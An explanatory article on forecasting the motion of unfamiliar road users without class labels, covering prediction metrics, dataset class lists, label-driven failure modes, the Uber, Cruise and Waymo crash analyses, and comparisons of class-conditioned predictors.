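# Predicting the motion of unfamiliar road users without class labels, and what it means for autonomous-vehicle reliability

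## What a trajectory predictor does and where class labels enter

Trajectory prediction, or motion forecasting, estimates where the road users around a vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Road users include anything that moves in traffic, from a lorry to a wheelchair or a horse. An autonomous vehicle needs these forecasts because other road users may move into its planned path before it gets there. Most trajectory predictors learn from recordings in which each road user has a class label from a short list, such as vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, and many also use the label when they forecast. Real streets contain types of road user that are not on these lists. To judge whether a predictor would cope better without class labels, we first need to know how it uses them.

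In the usual design, prediction is the third of four steps. Detection finds objects in camera images and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and puts a box around each one. Tracking links the boxes from successive moments into a tracking history, the sequence of one road user's past positions. Prediction uses that history to forecast the road user's future positions. Planning then discards any path for the vehicle that would lead to a collision if the forecasts were correct (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*).

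Class labels enter this chain well before the predictor. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective on a widely used driving dataset, defines detection as locating and classifying objects "from a set of predefined classes", and it defines tracking over such a set too. A predictor at the end of this chain receives only the objects that a detector trained on a predefined list of classes has located.

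Some systems detect and forecast jointly, including that of Aurora, which builds self-driving lorries. The survey *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) distinguishes scenario-based forecasting, which starts from finished tracks, from perception-based forecasting, which starts from sensor data. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) object in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that benchmarks tend to assume error-free input from detection and tracking, which no vehicle on the road has.

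### The task and its metrics

Let $x_{-H},\dots,x_0$ be the states of one road user (position, heading, speed) from $H$ time steps ago up to now, and let $M$ stand for the map and the histories of its neighbours. The predictor $f$ returns $K$ possible future paths, each with a confidence $c_k$:

$$f(x_{-H:0},\,M)=\{(\hat y^{\,k},\,c_k)\}_{k=1}^{K},\qquad \hat y^{\,k}=(\hat y^{\,k}_1,\dots,\hat y^{\,k}_T)$$

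*Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) gives $K=6$ as the typical number of predicted paths. A predictor outputs several paths because one past can have several futures. For example, a car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either. The time spans vary by benchmark. Waymo's *Motion Prediction* challenge supplies one second of history and requires an eight-second forecast, while Argoverse 2, a dataset from the company Argo AI, supplies five seconds and requires six.

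Researchers score the paths against the true future $y_1,\dots,y_T$. For a single road user, the two standard distance metrics, as Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, define them, come to this:

$$\text{minADE}=\min_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-\hat y^{\,k}_t\rVert,\qquad \text{minFDE}=\min_k \lVert y_T-\hat y^{\,k}_T\rVert$$

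minADE is the average distance between the true path and the best forecast, and minFDE is the distance at the final moment. The miss rate is the share of road users for whom no forecast ends close enough to the true position. In Argoverse 2, close enough means within 2 m. Waymo uses a rectangle aligned with the direction of travel. At eight seconds, it allows errors of up to 6 m along that direction and 3 m across it, and half as much for slow-moving road users.

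Suppose a predictor returns two forecasts over three time steps. The first is off by 1, 2 and 3 m, so its average error is 2 m and its final error is 3 m. The second is off by 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, so its average error is 1 m and its final error is 1.5 m. Only the better forecast counts, so minADE is 1 m and minFDE is 1.5 m, which is not a miss under the Argoverse 2 rule. Without the second forecast, both figures would double and the case would count as a miss.

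Taking the minimum hides bad forecasts. A third forecast that sent the road user through a wall would leave both figures unchanged, even if it carried the highest confidence. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE keeps improving as a model is allowed more forecasts, regardless of how good its confidences are. Knoche and colleagues point out that the metrics also conflict, since distance metrics reward bunching the forecasts together, while metrics based on landing within a window reward spreading them out.

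Pooling all types into one score also hides errors on the rare ones. In *Argoverse 2*, Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested a nearest-neighbour baseline, which forecasts by matching the observed track to similar recorded ones. Its minFDE was 5.87 m for vehicles, 2.80 m for cyclists, 1.31 m for pedestrians and 5.52 m overall. Vehicles made up 8,713 of the 9,955 cases, so they largely determine the overall figure. If the error for the 39 motorcyclists doubled from 5.07 m, the overall figure would rise by only two centimetres. Pedestrians move slowly, so their low error does not mean that they are easy to predict, and Wilson and colleagues warn that a small error about a pedestrian can matter more than a large one about a car.

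### Where class can enter a predictor

The simplest way for a class label to enter a predictor is as an input feature. Each track in Argoverse 2 has a category as well as a location, heading and velocity. A network that receives the category can learn, for example, that objects labelled "pedestrian" may reverse direction within a step. A predictor that uses the label in this way, or has separate parts for each class, is a class-conditioned predictor.

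Some systems go further and use separate models for different kinds of road user. Abdel Madjid and colleagues report that Apollo, an open-source driving platform, has one predictor for obstacles that lanes do not constrain and others for vehicles in lanes, and that later versions added a pedestrian model. If the class label determines which model is used, a mislabelled road user gets a forecast from a model built for something else.

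Class labels can also limit which futures a predictor considers. *MultiPath* (2019) starts from anchor trajectories, which are template paths to which the network assigns probabilities and corrections. If a designer draws up separate templates for each class instead of one set for everybody, the label narrows the options before the road user's own motion has any influence. Similarly, a predictor may first guess a destination and then fill in the route, using lane ends as destinations for cars and the far side of a crossing for pedestrians. Neither kind of destination fits a mobility scooter travelling along the gutter. Maps can also include assumptions about class, as in Argoverse 2, where every lane segment has an attribute for the types of vehicle that may legally use it.

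Last, class can decide which objects get a forecast at all. *CAMNet* (2025) presents a predictor built around Cooperative Awareness Messages, which vehicles broadcast about themselves by radio. Because only vehicle-like road users appear in those messages, it uses only the cars, motorcycles and buses from Argoverse 2. That is reasonable for its purpose, but this kind of filtering doesn't show up in the metrics, because an object with no forecast contributes no error. This makes it the easiest of the five routes to overlook.

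### The lists in the main datasets

| Dataset | Class names | Road users to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist | all three classes |
| Argoverse 2 (forecasting) | vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist, bus; also static, background, construction, riderless bicycle, unknown | the first five |
| nuScenes | 23 classes, mobility devices among them | vehicles |
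| Stanford Drone | pedestrian, bicyclist, skateboarder, cart, car, bus | all six, though some researchers merge them |

According to Waymo's format description, each track has one of only three object types, so a rider on a horse must be assigned one of those types or none.

The number of classes in nuScenes falls at each step from annotation to detection, tracking and prediction. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) had annotators label 23 classes, with the most common about 10,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Their detection task uses 10. The tracking task uses seven, which Weights & Biases' *The nuScenes Dataset* lists as bicycle, bus, car, motorcycle, pedestrian, trailer and truck. The prediction task covers only vehicles. The tracking and prediction tasks therefore leave out the mobility devices that annotators drew boxes around.

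Argoverse 2 has the same gap between two of its parts. The taxonomy for its sensor recordings includes dogs, strollers, wheelchairs and people on wheeled devices. The list in its *Motion Forecasting* guide has only ten classes, and it groups "unknown", the class for objects the labelling system could not identify, with the static objects.

The Stanford Drone Dataset consists of overhead video of a university campus, and *Multi-Agent Tensor Fusion for Contextual Trajectory Prediction* (2019) treats it as a pedestrian crowd dataset. It is the only one of the four with skateboarders as a class to forecast, which makes it attractive for work on unusual types, but it has few examples of them. *Trajectory Prediction using Generative Adversarial Network in Multi-Class Scenarios* (2021), which feeds the class label to its predictor, counts about 11,200 pedestrians and 6,400 bicyclists, but only 300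 skateboarders, 200 carts and 100 buses. Researchers also regroup the classes. *Multi-modal Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021) puts skateboarders in with cyclists, and carts in with cars and buses. Class lists reflect the choices of whoever published or used the data, so the same skateboarder can be classed differently in different experiments.

### What "without class labels" can mean

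Training a predictor involves future positions, boxes and tracks, and class names. All three serve as labels, and they differ greatly in cost.

Any recording of tracks already contains the future positions that a predictor is trained to predict. Given the first five seconds of an eleven-second recording, for example, the predictor has to match the remaining six. Wilson and colleagues call this the ability to "self-label" data. Training is self-supervised when its targets come from the recorded data rather than from human annotation, so ordinary trajectory prediction is already self-supervised in that narrow sense.

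Before a dataset can include boxes and tracks, a person or an algorithm has to find the objects. For nuScenes, human annotators marked each object with a category, an identifier that persists through the scene, and a box giving its position, size and heading. Ettinger and colleagues judged hand labelling too expensive at Waymo's scale and used an algorithm. A detector proposes boxes in each lidar frame, a tracker links them, and another network refines them using the entire recording, including later frames. On five test segments, the resulting vehicle boxes were about as accurate as human ones. Argo AI also used a tracking algorithm for Argoverse 2, and Wilson and colleagues state that its tracks contain the errors typical of a real-time tracker. Labels that an algorithm produces instead of a person are called pseudo-labels.

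Class names need one thing more, a fixed list that someone wrote beforehand.

Prediction "without class labels", or class-agnostic prediction, can mean two things. In some methods, the predictor still receives tracked boxes, but with no label to distinguish a bus from a pony. Other methods remove the boxes and tracks too, such as those that forecast which cells of a grid around the vehicle will be occupied. Removing only the labels protects against a wrong or missing label, but it does not help with a road user that the detector never boxed, because the detector may still depend on a list of classes.

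### Four ways to be unfamiliar

An unseen type is one absent from the predictor's training data, whether or not it has a name. If the training data includes skateboarders labeled "cyclist", the predictor has seen the type without having a name for it. Wheelchair users have a name and boxes in nuScenes, but they are an unseen type for a predictor trained only on that dataset's vehicles. Many claims about generalization cover only whether a type has a name or only whether the predictor has trained on it.

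Moving to a new city is a different kind of novelty from meeting a new type of road user. Yandex Research's *Vehicle Motion Prediction* task trains on vehicles in Moscow and tests on vehicles in other cities and other weather, so the roads and habits change but the type stays the same. A new city can also change how often a predictor meets a type, even when no type is new. Wilson and colleagues found that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit. They also tested a model on the vehicle-like road users of Argoverse 2. Its minFDE was 2.91 m after training on that dataset and 6.82 m after training on the older Argoverse 1.1. The training sets differed in their cities, scene selection, forecast length and types of road user (the older set had only vehicles), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to type.

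A third case is rare behaviour by a known type, such as a car making a U-turn or running a red light. Dataset builders address this by searching their recordings for unusual manoeuvres. Wang and colleagues likewise list unseen agents, behaviours and contexts separately among the things a deployed system will meet.

Finally, the detector may fail, even on types that are on the list, and leave the predictor with a history that has gaps or with no history at all. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, a strong detector performed poorly on wheelchairs, strollers, dogs and wheeled devices such as e-scooters, despite a good deal of training data for each. Forecasting benchmarks largely miss this problem. Argoverse 2, for example, scores only road users whose tracks are complete for all eleven seconds. If trackers also tend to lose unfamiliar road users, which seems likely given those detection results,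 the scores leave out many of the cases that matter most here. Any of these four causes could explain a bad forecast for a wheelchair user in an unfamiliar city, or a crash that looks like a prediction error. Separating them requires a test that changes one thing at a time.

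## How class-dependent prediction fails on unfamiliar road users

A class-conditioned predictor receives a label for every road user, even one that fits no class. The detector may give that road user the nearest class, label it "other", or switch between labels from one moment to the next. Even a correct label can lead to a wrong prediction if a bus or pickup moves in a way that is unusual for its class.

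Accidents involving Uber, Cruise and Waymo vehicles are real examples of these errors. The road users involved (a pedestrian, a bus and a pickup) were all of types found on ordinary class lists, so the accidents are evidence of how assumptions tied to a type can fail, not of how prediction fails on strictly unseen types.

### A wrong label

An e-scooter rider is easy to mislabel because the rider can look like a pedestrian from afar but travel about as fast as a cyclist. Rasch and Pai (2026) describe this mismatch in *MicroVision*, a dataset of street images from Gothenburg. They also note that some image datasets label both riders and pedestrians as "person", and that others leave e-scooters out.

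Suppose a detector labels a rider travelling at 6 m/s as a pedestrian, and the predictor forecasts a walking speed of 1.5 m/s. After three seconds, the rider has travelled 18 m, which is 13.5 m farther than forecast. The error passes 2 m, the Argoverse 2 limit for a miss, within half a second. If the rider is 15 m from a cycle crossing that the vehicle is about to turn across, the vehicle has 2.5 seconds to clear the crossing before the rider arrives, rather than the 10 seconds implied by the forecast.

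This is the extreme case, in which the label alone sets the speed. A predictor also receives the tracking history, which shows an object moving at 6 m/s. As a simple model, suppose the predictor puts weight $w$ on the typical speed $v_c$ of the class and the rest on the observed speed $v$. If the rider keeps going at the same speed, the error after $t$ seconds is

$$e(t)=w\,|v-v_c|\,t$$

With $w=1$ the error at three seconds is 13.5 m, and with $w=0.5$ it is 6.75 m. Real networks have no explicit $w$, and the label's influence depends on training. If the training set has no pedestrians moving at 6 m/s, it contains no examples of how to predict motion when the label is inconsistent with the speed in this way.

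In at least one experiment, class labels affected a predictor's forecasts more than recorded motion did. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, built a predictor that receives the probability of each class along with the motion. In one scene, they manually set every road user to "pedestrian" with full certainty. The forecasts for the cars changed to normal walking speed, although the cars' recorded motion was the same. The forecast for the real pedestrian hardly changed. They describe this as the desired behaviour because it lets a researcher test what the predictor would do if an object were something else, but on the road it is desirable only if the label is right.

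When a car was mislabeled "pedestrian", the forecast from an older predictor, Trajectron++, became much more uncertain, which changed the autonomous vehicle's planned path. A wrong label can therefore make a vehicle brake or swerve for no reason, as well as miss a real danger. Each of these results comes from a single illustrated scene, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

Removing class labels would not prevent every failure, because a predictor also depends on the motion in its training data. *Motion Inspired Unsupervised Perception and Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that a predictor trained only on vulnerable road users forecast vehicle motion poorly.

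### An "other" class with no expected motion

A class such as "other" or "unknown" has no typical motion, so the designers have to choose how the predictor handles objects in it. One option is to assume that the object stays where it is. For the scooter rider, that is worse than the pedestrian label, because the forecast is off by the full 18 m after three seconds.

A predictor can also publish no forecast. According to the Autoware Foundation's documentation, *autoware simpl prediction*, one predictor in the open-source driving system Autoware publishes forecasts only for objects whose labels are on a configured list. "Unknown" is a separate label, so if the list contains only vehicles and pedestrians, an unidentified object gets no forecast from this predictor, however clearly the sensors detect its motion.

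Whether either choice is reasonable depends on what ends up in the "unknown" class, which varies widely between datasets. Ivanovic and colleagues tested Trajectron++ on two of them. In Lyft Level 5, recorded in Palo Alto, about 72% of objects were unknown. Trajectron++'s average error over three seconds was 0.18 m for these objects and 0.77 m for cars, probably because most of the unknown objects barely moved. The other dataset, from Tokyo, had only about 200 unknown objects. The average error there was 1.44 m for unknown objects, 0.57 m for cars and 0.50 m for pedestrians.

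Two hundred objects is a small sample, but a rule that predicts unknown objects will stay still would probably score very well in Palo Alto and badly in Tokyo. A developer who tested the rule only on the Palo Alto dataset would have no reason to doubt it.

### A label that keeps changing

A perception system classifies an object repeatedly as new sensor data arrive, and the label can change. In the Lyft data, Ivanovic and colleagues found that 2.1% of road users changed their most likely label at least once while in view. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, but about 14,500 road users switched from one known class to another. Distance does not explain every switch. The system relabeled a car in the middle of an intersection about 20 m away as a pedestrian, and a pedestrian waiting to cross less than 10 m away as a car.

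To remove wrong labels, Ivanovic and colleagues took a majority vote within a half-second window, but it corrected only 1–3% of the cases, which means that most wrong labels lasted too long for this to work. A longer window would delay the response to a label that had changed for good reason. The system's confidence was not much help either, because the most likely class had an average probability above 90% even though the dataset contained these label switches.

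A change of label can harm the forecast in two ways. The predictor assumes a different typical motion for each label, so the planner may receive a path along the lane at one moment and a path across it at the next. The software may also treat the relabelled object as new and drop its tracking history. The predictor then has no record of the object's speed or direction until it has observed several new positions.

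A person pushing a bicycle is especially likely to cause this problem. Rasch and Pai needed a rule for this case. They counted a person riding a bicycle as one object, a cyclist, and a person pushing one as two, a pedestrian and a bicycle. One of the detectors they trained with this rule correctly found pedestrians pushing bicycles but sometimes also reported a cyclist in the same place.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

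On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 m/s) with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the software's recorded labels and forecasts in its *Vehicle Automation Report*.

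Uber's software assigned goals to objects based on their labels and positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. The software then combined the goal with the object's tracking history to generate possible paths. If the label changed, it stopped using the history from before the change. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the SUV's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could use their measured velocity to predict a crossing if the label stayed "pedestrian" throughout.

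| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast | In the SUV's path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none | no |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | static | no |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | no |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, next to the SUV's | no |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between static and the left lane | no |
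| 2.6 | bicycle | static | no |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | no |
| 1.5 | other | static | partly |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | fully |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane | fully |

The woman was simply crossing the road, but none of the forecasts showed her doing so. She was level with the left-turn lanes 5.6 seconds before impact, had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds, and was partly in the SUV's lane at 1.5 seconds.

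This happened because of the rules. At 5.6 seconds, the radar estimated her speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no known velocity. It discarded her history again each time it changed her label. At 3.9 seconds, the label "vehicle" had lasted for 0.3 seconds, long enough for the software to use some history. But a person walks less than half a metre in that time, and the software assumed that a vehicle's goal was to travel along the lane.

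The static forecast at 1.5 seconds did a different kind of harm. The woman was now partly in the SUV's lane, so the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. The plan would have worked for a stationary object, but it was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later, and the software registered an emergency only at that point.

By that time, the SUV could not stop within the limits that Uber had set. It was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the maximum braking allowed was 7 m/s². The stopping distance at that rate is

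$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{19.3^2}{2\times 7}\approx 26.6\ \text{m}$$

The recorded speeds put the SUV about 22 m from the point of impact. The formula also underestimates the stopping distance, because it assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber limited the rate of increase in braking to 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. With this delay included, the stopping distance is nearly 40 m.

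The SUV could have braked harder. Tempe police estimated that it could slow at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m if the brakes act at once. It did not strictly need to stop, since the woman was still moving and slowing down would have given her more time to get clear.

Instead, the software suppressed braking for one second. Uber had included this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to step in. The software then had only 0.2 seconds left before impact, and it used them to sound an alert and begin planning a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at about 39 mph.

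An accurate forecast even slightly earlier could have given the SUV enough room to stop. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system predicted a bicycle continuing along the next lane, the SUV had about 48 m left. Even with Uber's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up, it needed about 42 m to stop if it began braking immediately.

In its final report, the NTSB gave three reasons for the bad forecasts: the software never identified the woman as a pedestrian, it discarded an object's history when it relabelled the object, and it assigned no goal to pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Because of the third, the right label alone might not have been enough. The situation was not very unusual, since Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

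Prediction was only part of what went wrong. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight of testing also contributed.

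After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. The new version still relied on labels, because it predicted an object's path from both its past positions and the goals associated with its class. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to Uber, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. It started braking more than four seconds before the impact, and the NTSB reports that this prevented the crash in the simulation.

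This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history. Uber had also added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, removed the one-second delay and allowed the vehicle to brake when it could only make a collision less severe. More importantly, the new version labeled the woman correctly from early on, so the simulation provides little evidence of how well it would have handled a label that kept changing.

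Tests of the Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, suggest that this separate safeguard could have prevented the collision or reduced the impact speed despite the bad forecast. In Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, the standard system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

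A class-agnostic predictor that kept the woman's whole motion history would have had several seconds of steady sideways movement to work with, and would probably have forecast her crossing. However, neither Uber's simulation nor the tests of the Volvo system examined this, and such a predictor would still have needed a tracker that could follow her continuously.

### A correct label with unusual motion

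A system can also identify a road user correctly and still make the wrong forecast. On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), a filing to the US road safety regulator, lists the conditions that produced the error. The car first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus then pulled out from a stop, its rear section completely hid the front one. Within a few seconds, the bus slowed down close in front of the car.

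Cruise's software inferred that the hidden front section of the bus was still moving forward and would take the rear section with it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, but nobody was hurt. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the software made this mistake partly because it had recognised that the bus could bend, and so forecast that the rear would follow the front's predicted path. It gave this forecast priority over the actual movement of the rear section, which was visibly slowing.

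The vehicle might well have braked sooner if its predictor had treated the visible rear section as an ordinary object, but that doesn't make such a predictor better overall. When an articulated bus turns a corner, its rear section follows the front, and a predictor that ignores the joint may get the path of the rear wrong. The predictor failed in this case because it relied on an assumption about the vehicle type when the sensors showed something different. A class-agnostic predictor could make a similar mistake with any object it had partly lost from view.

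Cruise had introduced the faulty behaviour in a software release on 12 January. It recalled the software on 300 vehicles and reported that an update two days after the collision had fixed the problem. By the time of the collision, its cars had driven more than a million miles without a person at the wheel, and the company knew of no other collision with this cause. The combination of conditions therefore appears to be rare, but the mileage is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of it came before the faulty release or without an articulated bus nearby.

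The Waymo case involved an even more ordinary type of vehicle, a tow truck. On 11 December 2023, it was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the truck as driving straight along a shared center turn lane while the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo vehicle approaching from behind in that travel lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, with no riders aboard and no injuries.

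In Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a blog post, the stated cause is a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Waymo does not name the assumption that failed. One common assumption would produce this kind of error, though. Many predictors treat a vehicle as something that always moves in the direction in which it points, or directly backwards. With speed $v$ and heading $\theta$, its motion is

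$$\dot x=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta$$

This is called the unicycle model, and Ivanovic and colleagues used a version of it for vehicles in one of the predictors they tested. It keeps a forecast car from sliding sideways, which real cars seldom do, but a pickup dragged at an angle by a tow truck does. If the pickup's body is at an angle $\varphi$ to its direction of travel, the model shifts the forecast sideways by $vt\sin\varphi$ in time $t$ at speed $v$. At 10 m/s and 20°, this comes to almost 7 m after two seconds, or about two lanes. The planner could then respond as if the pickup were about to leave its lane, when it was going to stay in it.

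A momentary sensor fault is an unlikely explanation, because two vehicles made contact with the same object a few minutes apart. Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles, finished updating them by 12 January 2024, and judged such encounters to be exceptionally rare.

Dropping the label "vehicle" would not necessarily have prevented these contacts. A class-agnostic predictor that still receives the heading of each box can learn from thousands of ordinary cars that objects move the way they point, and it would then make the same mistake with the pickup. A predictor that received only past positions could not have relied on heading, and those positions showed an object moving steadily along the road.

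## Choosing what to tell the predictor about a road user's type

A correct class label helps predict how a road user is likely to move, but the accidents in the previous section suggest that labels can also be a liability. A designer has four main options: give the predictor a single class label, the perception system's probability for each class, a group that an algorithm has learned from motion, or no information about type.

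Suppose a mobility scooter is travelling along a pavement at 3 m/s, and the training data contained no mobility scooters.

| Option | What the predictor receives | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | "pedestrian", for instance | leans towards the way pedestrians move |
| Class probabilities | 50% pedestrian, 40% cyclist, 10% vehicle, for instance | draws on several classes, if the classifier is unsure |
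| Learned group | the group whose motion is most similar | leans towards what known road users in that group do |
| No type information | only the history and surroundings | depends on how all the known types moved in similar situations |

The last column follows from how the methods work. The experiments in this section tested only types that were in the training data, so they measure how much each option helps or hurts predictions for familiar road users.

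### What a correct label adds

A label is most useful when the tracking history contains little information. A parked car and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may both have stood still for three seconds, yet the pedestrian could be in the road a second later. A label also helps when the tracker has followed a road user for only two or three frames. Labels remain common in recent work. *LongComp* (2025), which studies prediction in unfamiliar combinations of circumstances, still gives the predictor each road user's type as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for the road user's class and a 0 for every other class.

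*Trajectory Prediction for Heterogeneous Agents* (De Almeida, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct case for labels. It tests five predictors, each with and without the class label. An LSTM, which processes the history one step at a time, and a transformer, which compares all the steps at once, each return one path. A generative adversarial network (GAN) and a variational autoencoder (VAE) can each generate several. The fifth predictor uses a map of how people usually move at each spot, and the version given class labels has a separate map for each class.

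The study used two very different datasets. THÖR-MAGNI records people in a laboratory set up like an industrial workplace, where the classes are tasks such as carrying a box, carrying a bucket or visiting in a group. These classes are fairly balanced, with shares from 13.9% to 25.7%. The study also used seven scenes from the Stanford Drone Dataset, in which 64.6% of the road users were pedestrians, 34.3% bicyclists and only 1.1% cars. Each predictor received 3.2 seconds of motion and forecast the next 4.8. The table gives the average error of the most likely path, without and then with the class label, over ten random splits of the data.

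| Test | LSTM | Transformer | GAN | VAE | Motion map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, all (m) | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.87 → 0.80 |
| Stanford Drone, all (pixels) | 33.95 → 34.14 | 34.62 → 34.19 | 36.14 → 36.01 | 36.87 → 36.19 | 34.60 → 34.21 |
| Pedestrians | 18.63 → 18.76 | 18.99 → 19.00 | 20.26 → 20.21 | 20.92 → 20.09 | 19.88 → 19.69 |
| Bicyclists | 64.08 → 64.38 | 65.33 → 64.01 | 67.32 → 67.04 | 68.22 → 67.80 | 64.35 → 63.60 |
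| Cars | 8.44 → 8.66 | 9.36 → 9.64 | 10.99 → 10.51 | 10.83 → 10.41 | 9.95 → 8.73 |

In the laboratory, the label improved every predictor by 1% to 8%. The gains were largest for tasks with a distinctive pattern of movement. For people carrying a bucket, the motion map's error fell from 0.92 to 0.72 m. The label made little difference for visitors walking in groups, and the GAN's average error stayed at 0.80 m. De Almeida and colleagues suggest that these visitors moved in a less structured way, so knowing their class was less useful for predicting where they would go.

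The case for class labels is much weaker on actual road users. The largest overall gain from labels on Stanford Drone was 1.8%, for the VAE, and the LSTM did slightly worse with them. These differences are all smaller than the variation between runs. The figures for cars are close to meaningless because they varied by 7 to 11 pixels from run to run.

One likely reason for the contrast is that, for the laboratory data, the networks received positions as well as velocities, so a task label could help them learn where in that room box carriers tend to go. For Stanford Drone, they received only velocities, because the data came from several places. There, a label could only add information about how a class moves in general, most of which may already be clear from 3.2 seconds of observed motion. If so, a label should be more useful to a predictor that has a map.

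Learning from little data was still difficult with class labels, but the choice of predictor helped. When de Almeida and colleagues trained on only 10% of two laboratory scenarios, the class-conditioned motion map was more accurate than the LSTM and the transformer. The networks got worse as the data shrank, while the maps changed little, because a small sample was enough to capture the main flows of people. On the unbalanced Stanford data, with three forecasts allowed, the motion maps beat the GAN and the VAE at every amount of training data. Motion maps are therefore useful for a type with few examples, but if a type has no examples, the system can't build a map for it and has to borrow another class's map.

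Borrowing may be less harmful here than in a neural network, because the method limits the map's influence. At each step it starts from the current speed $\rho$ and moves it towards a speed $\rho_s$ sampled from the map:

$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\rho+(\rho_s-\rho)\,e^{-\beta(\rho_s-\rho)^2},\qquad \beta=5$$

The e-scooter rider from the previous section is moving at 6 m/s with the label "pedestrian". If the pedestrian map suggests 1.5 m/s, the exponent is $-5\times4.5^2\approx-101$, so the correction is practically zero and the forecast keeps the rider at 6 m/s. In that section's simple model, the weight $w$ on the class falls to zero when the label and the observed speed conflict. An ordinary network has no such rule unless a designer adds one.

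### Separate model parts for each class

A predictor can also use the label to choose between different internal parts or different maps. In *Road User Specific Trajectory Prediction in Mixed Traffic Using Map Data*, Boekema, Moustafa and colleagues (2025) tested how much should depend on the label, using recordings from the old centre of Delft, where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles share narrow streets.

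The starting point was PGP, a predictor that represents the road as a graph of short lane segments. An encoder combines the graph with the motion of nearby road users. One part of the decoder chooses a likely route through the graph, and another turns that route into a smooth path. The standard version already receives the class label but uses the same network weights for every class. Its graph contains only lanes in their legal direction, which suits cars better than pedestrians.

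Boekema and colleagues compared this version with three others. The first had a separate decoder for each class, the second added separate encoders, and the third added separate graphs. In the cyclist graph, lanes run both ways because cyclists in such streets often ignore lane direction. The pedestrian graph adds a point that represents standing still and eight short lines that extend outwards from the person in directions set by the nearest lane.

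The fully separate version was the most accurate for all three classes, while versions with only some separate parts gave mixed results. Without extra training data, the fully separate version reduced minADE for pedestrians by 14.8% compared with the standard version. Adding pre-training on automatically labelled tracks brought the total reduction to 22.2% for pedestrians, 20.0% for cyclists and 18.2% for vehicles travelling at up to 10 m/s, but these figures combine the effects of class-specific parts and more data.

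This is stronger evidence for using class than the Stanford Drone results, because the gain comes on top of a label the predictor already had. But the standard graph has no route across the road for pedestrians, and adding one would help any predictor. A class-agnostic predictor could receive the two-way lanes and the eight lines for every road user and choose among them from observed motion. Boekema and colleagues did not test that version, so their comparison can't separate the value of knowing the class from the value of a better map.

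Choosing a label for an unseen type is hardest in the fully separate version, because that one label determines the encoder, the decoder and the available routes. If the mobility scooter is labelled a "pedestrian", its routes are lines whose length matches the average walking speed in the training data. If it is labelled a "vehicle", it gets only legal lane routes and none along the pavement. The last part of the decoder can depart from the chosen route, which may partly correct a poor choice, but only if similar departures occurred in training.

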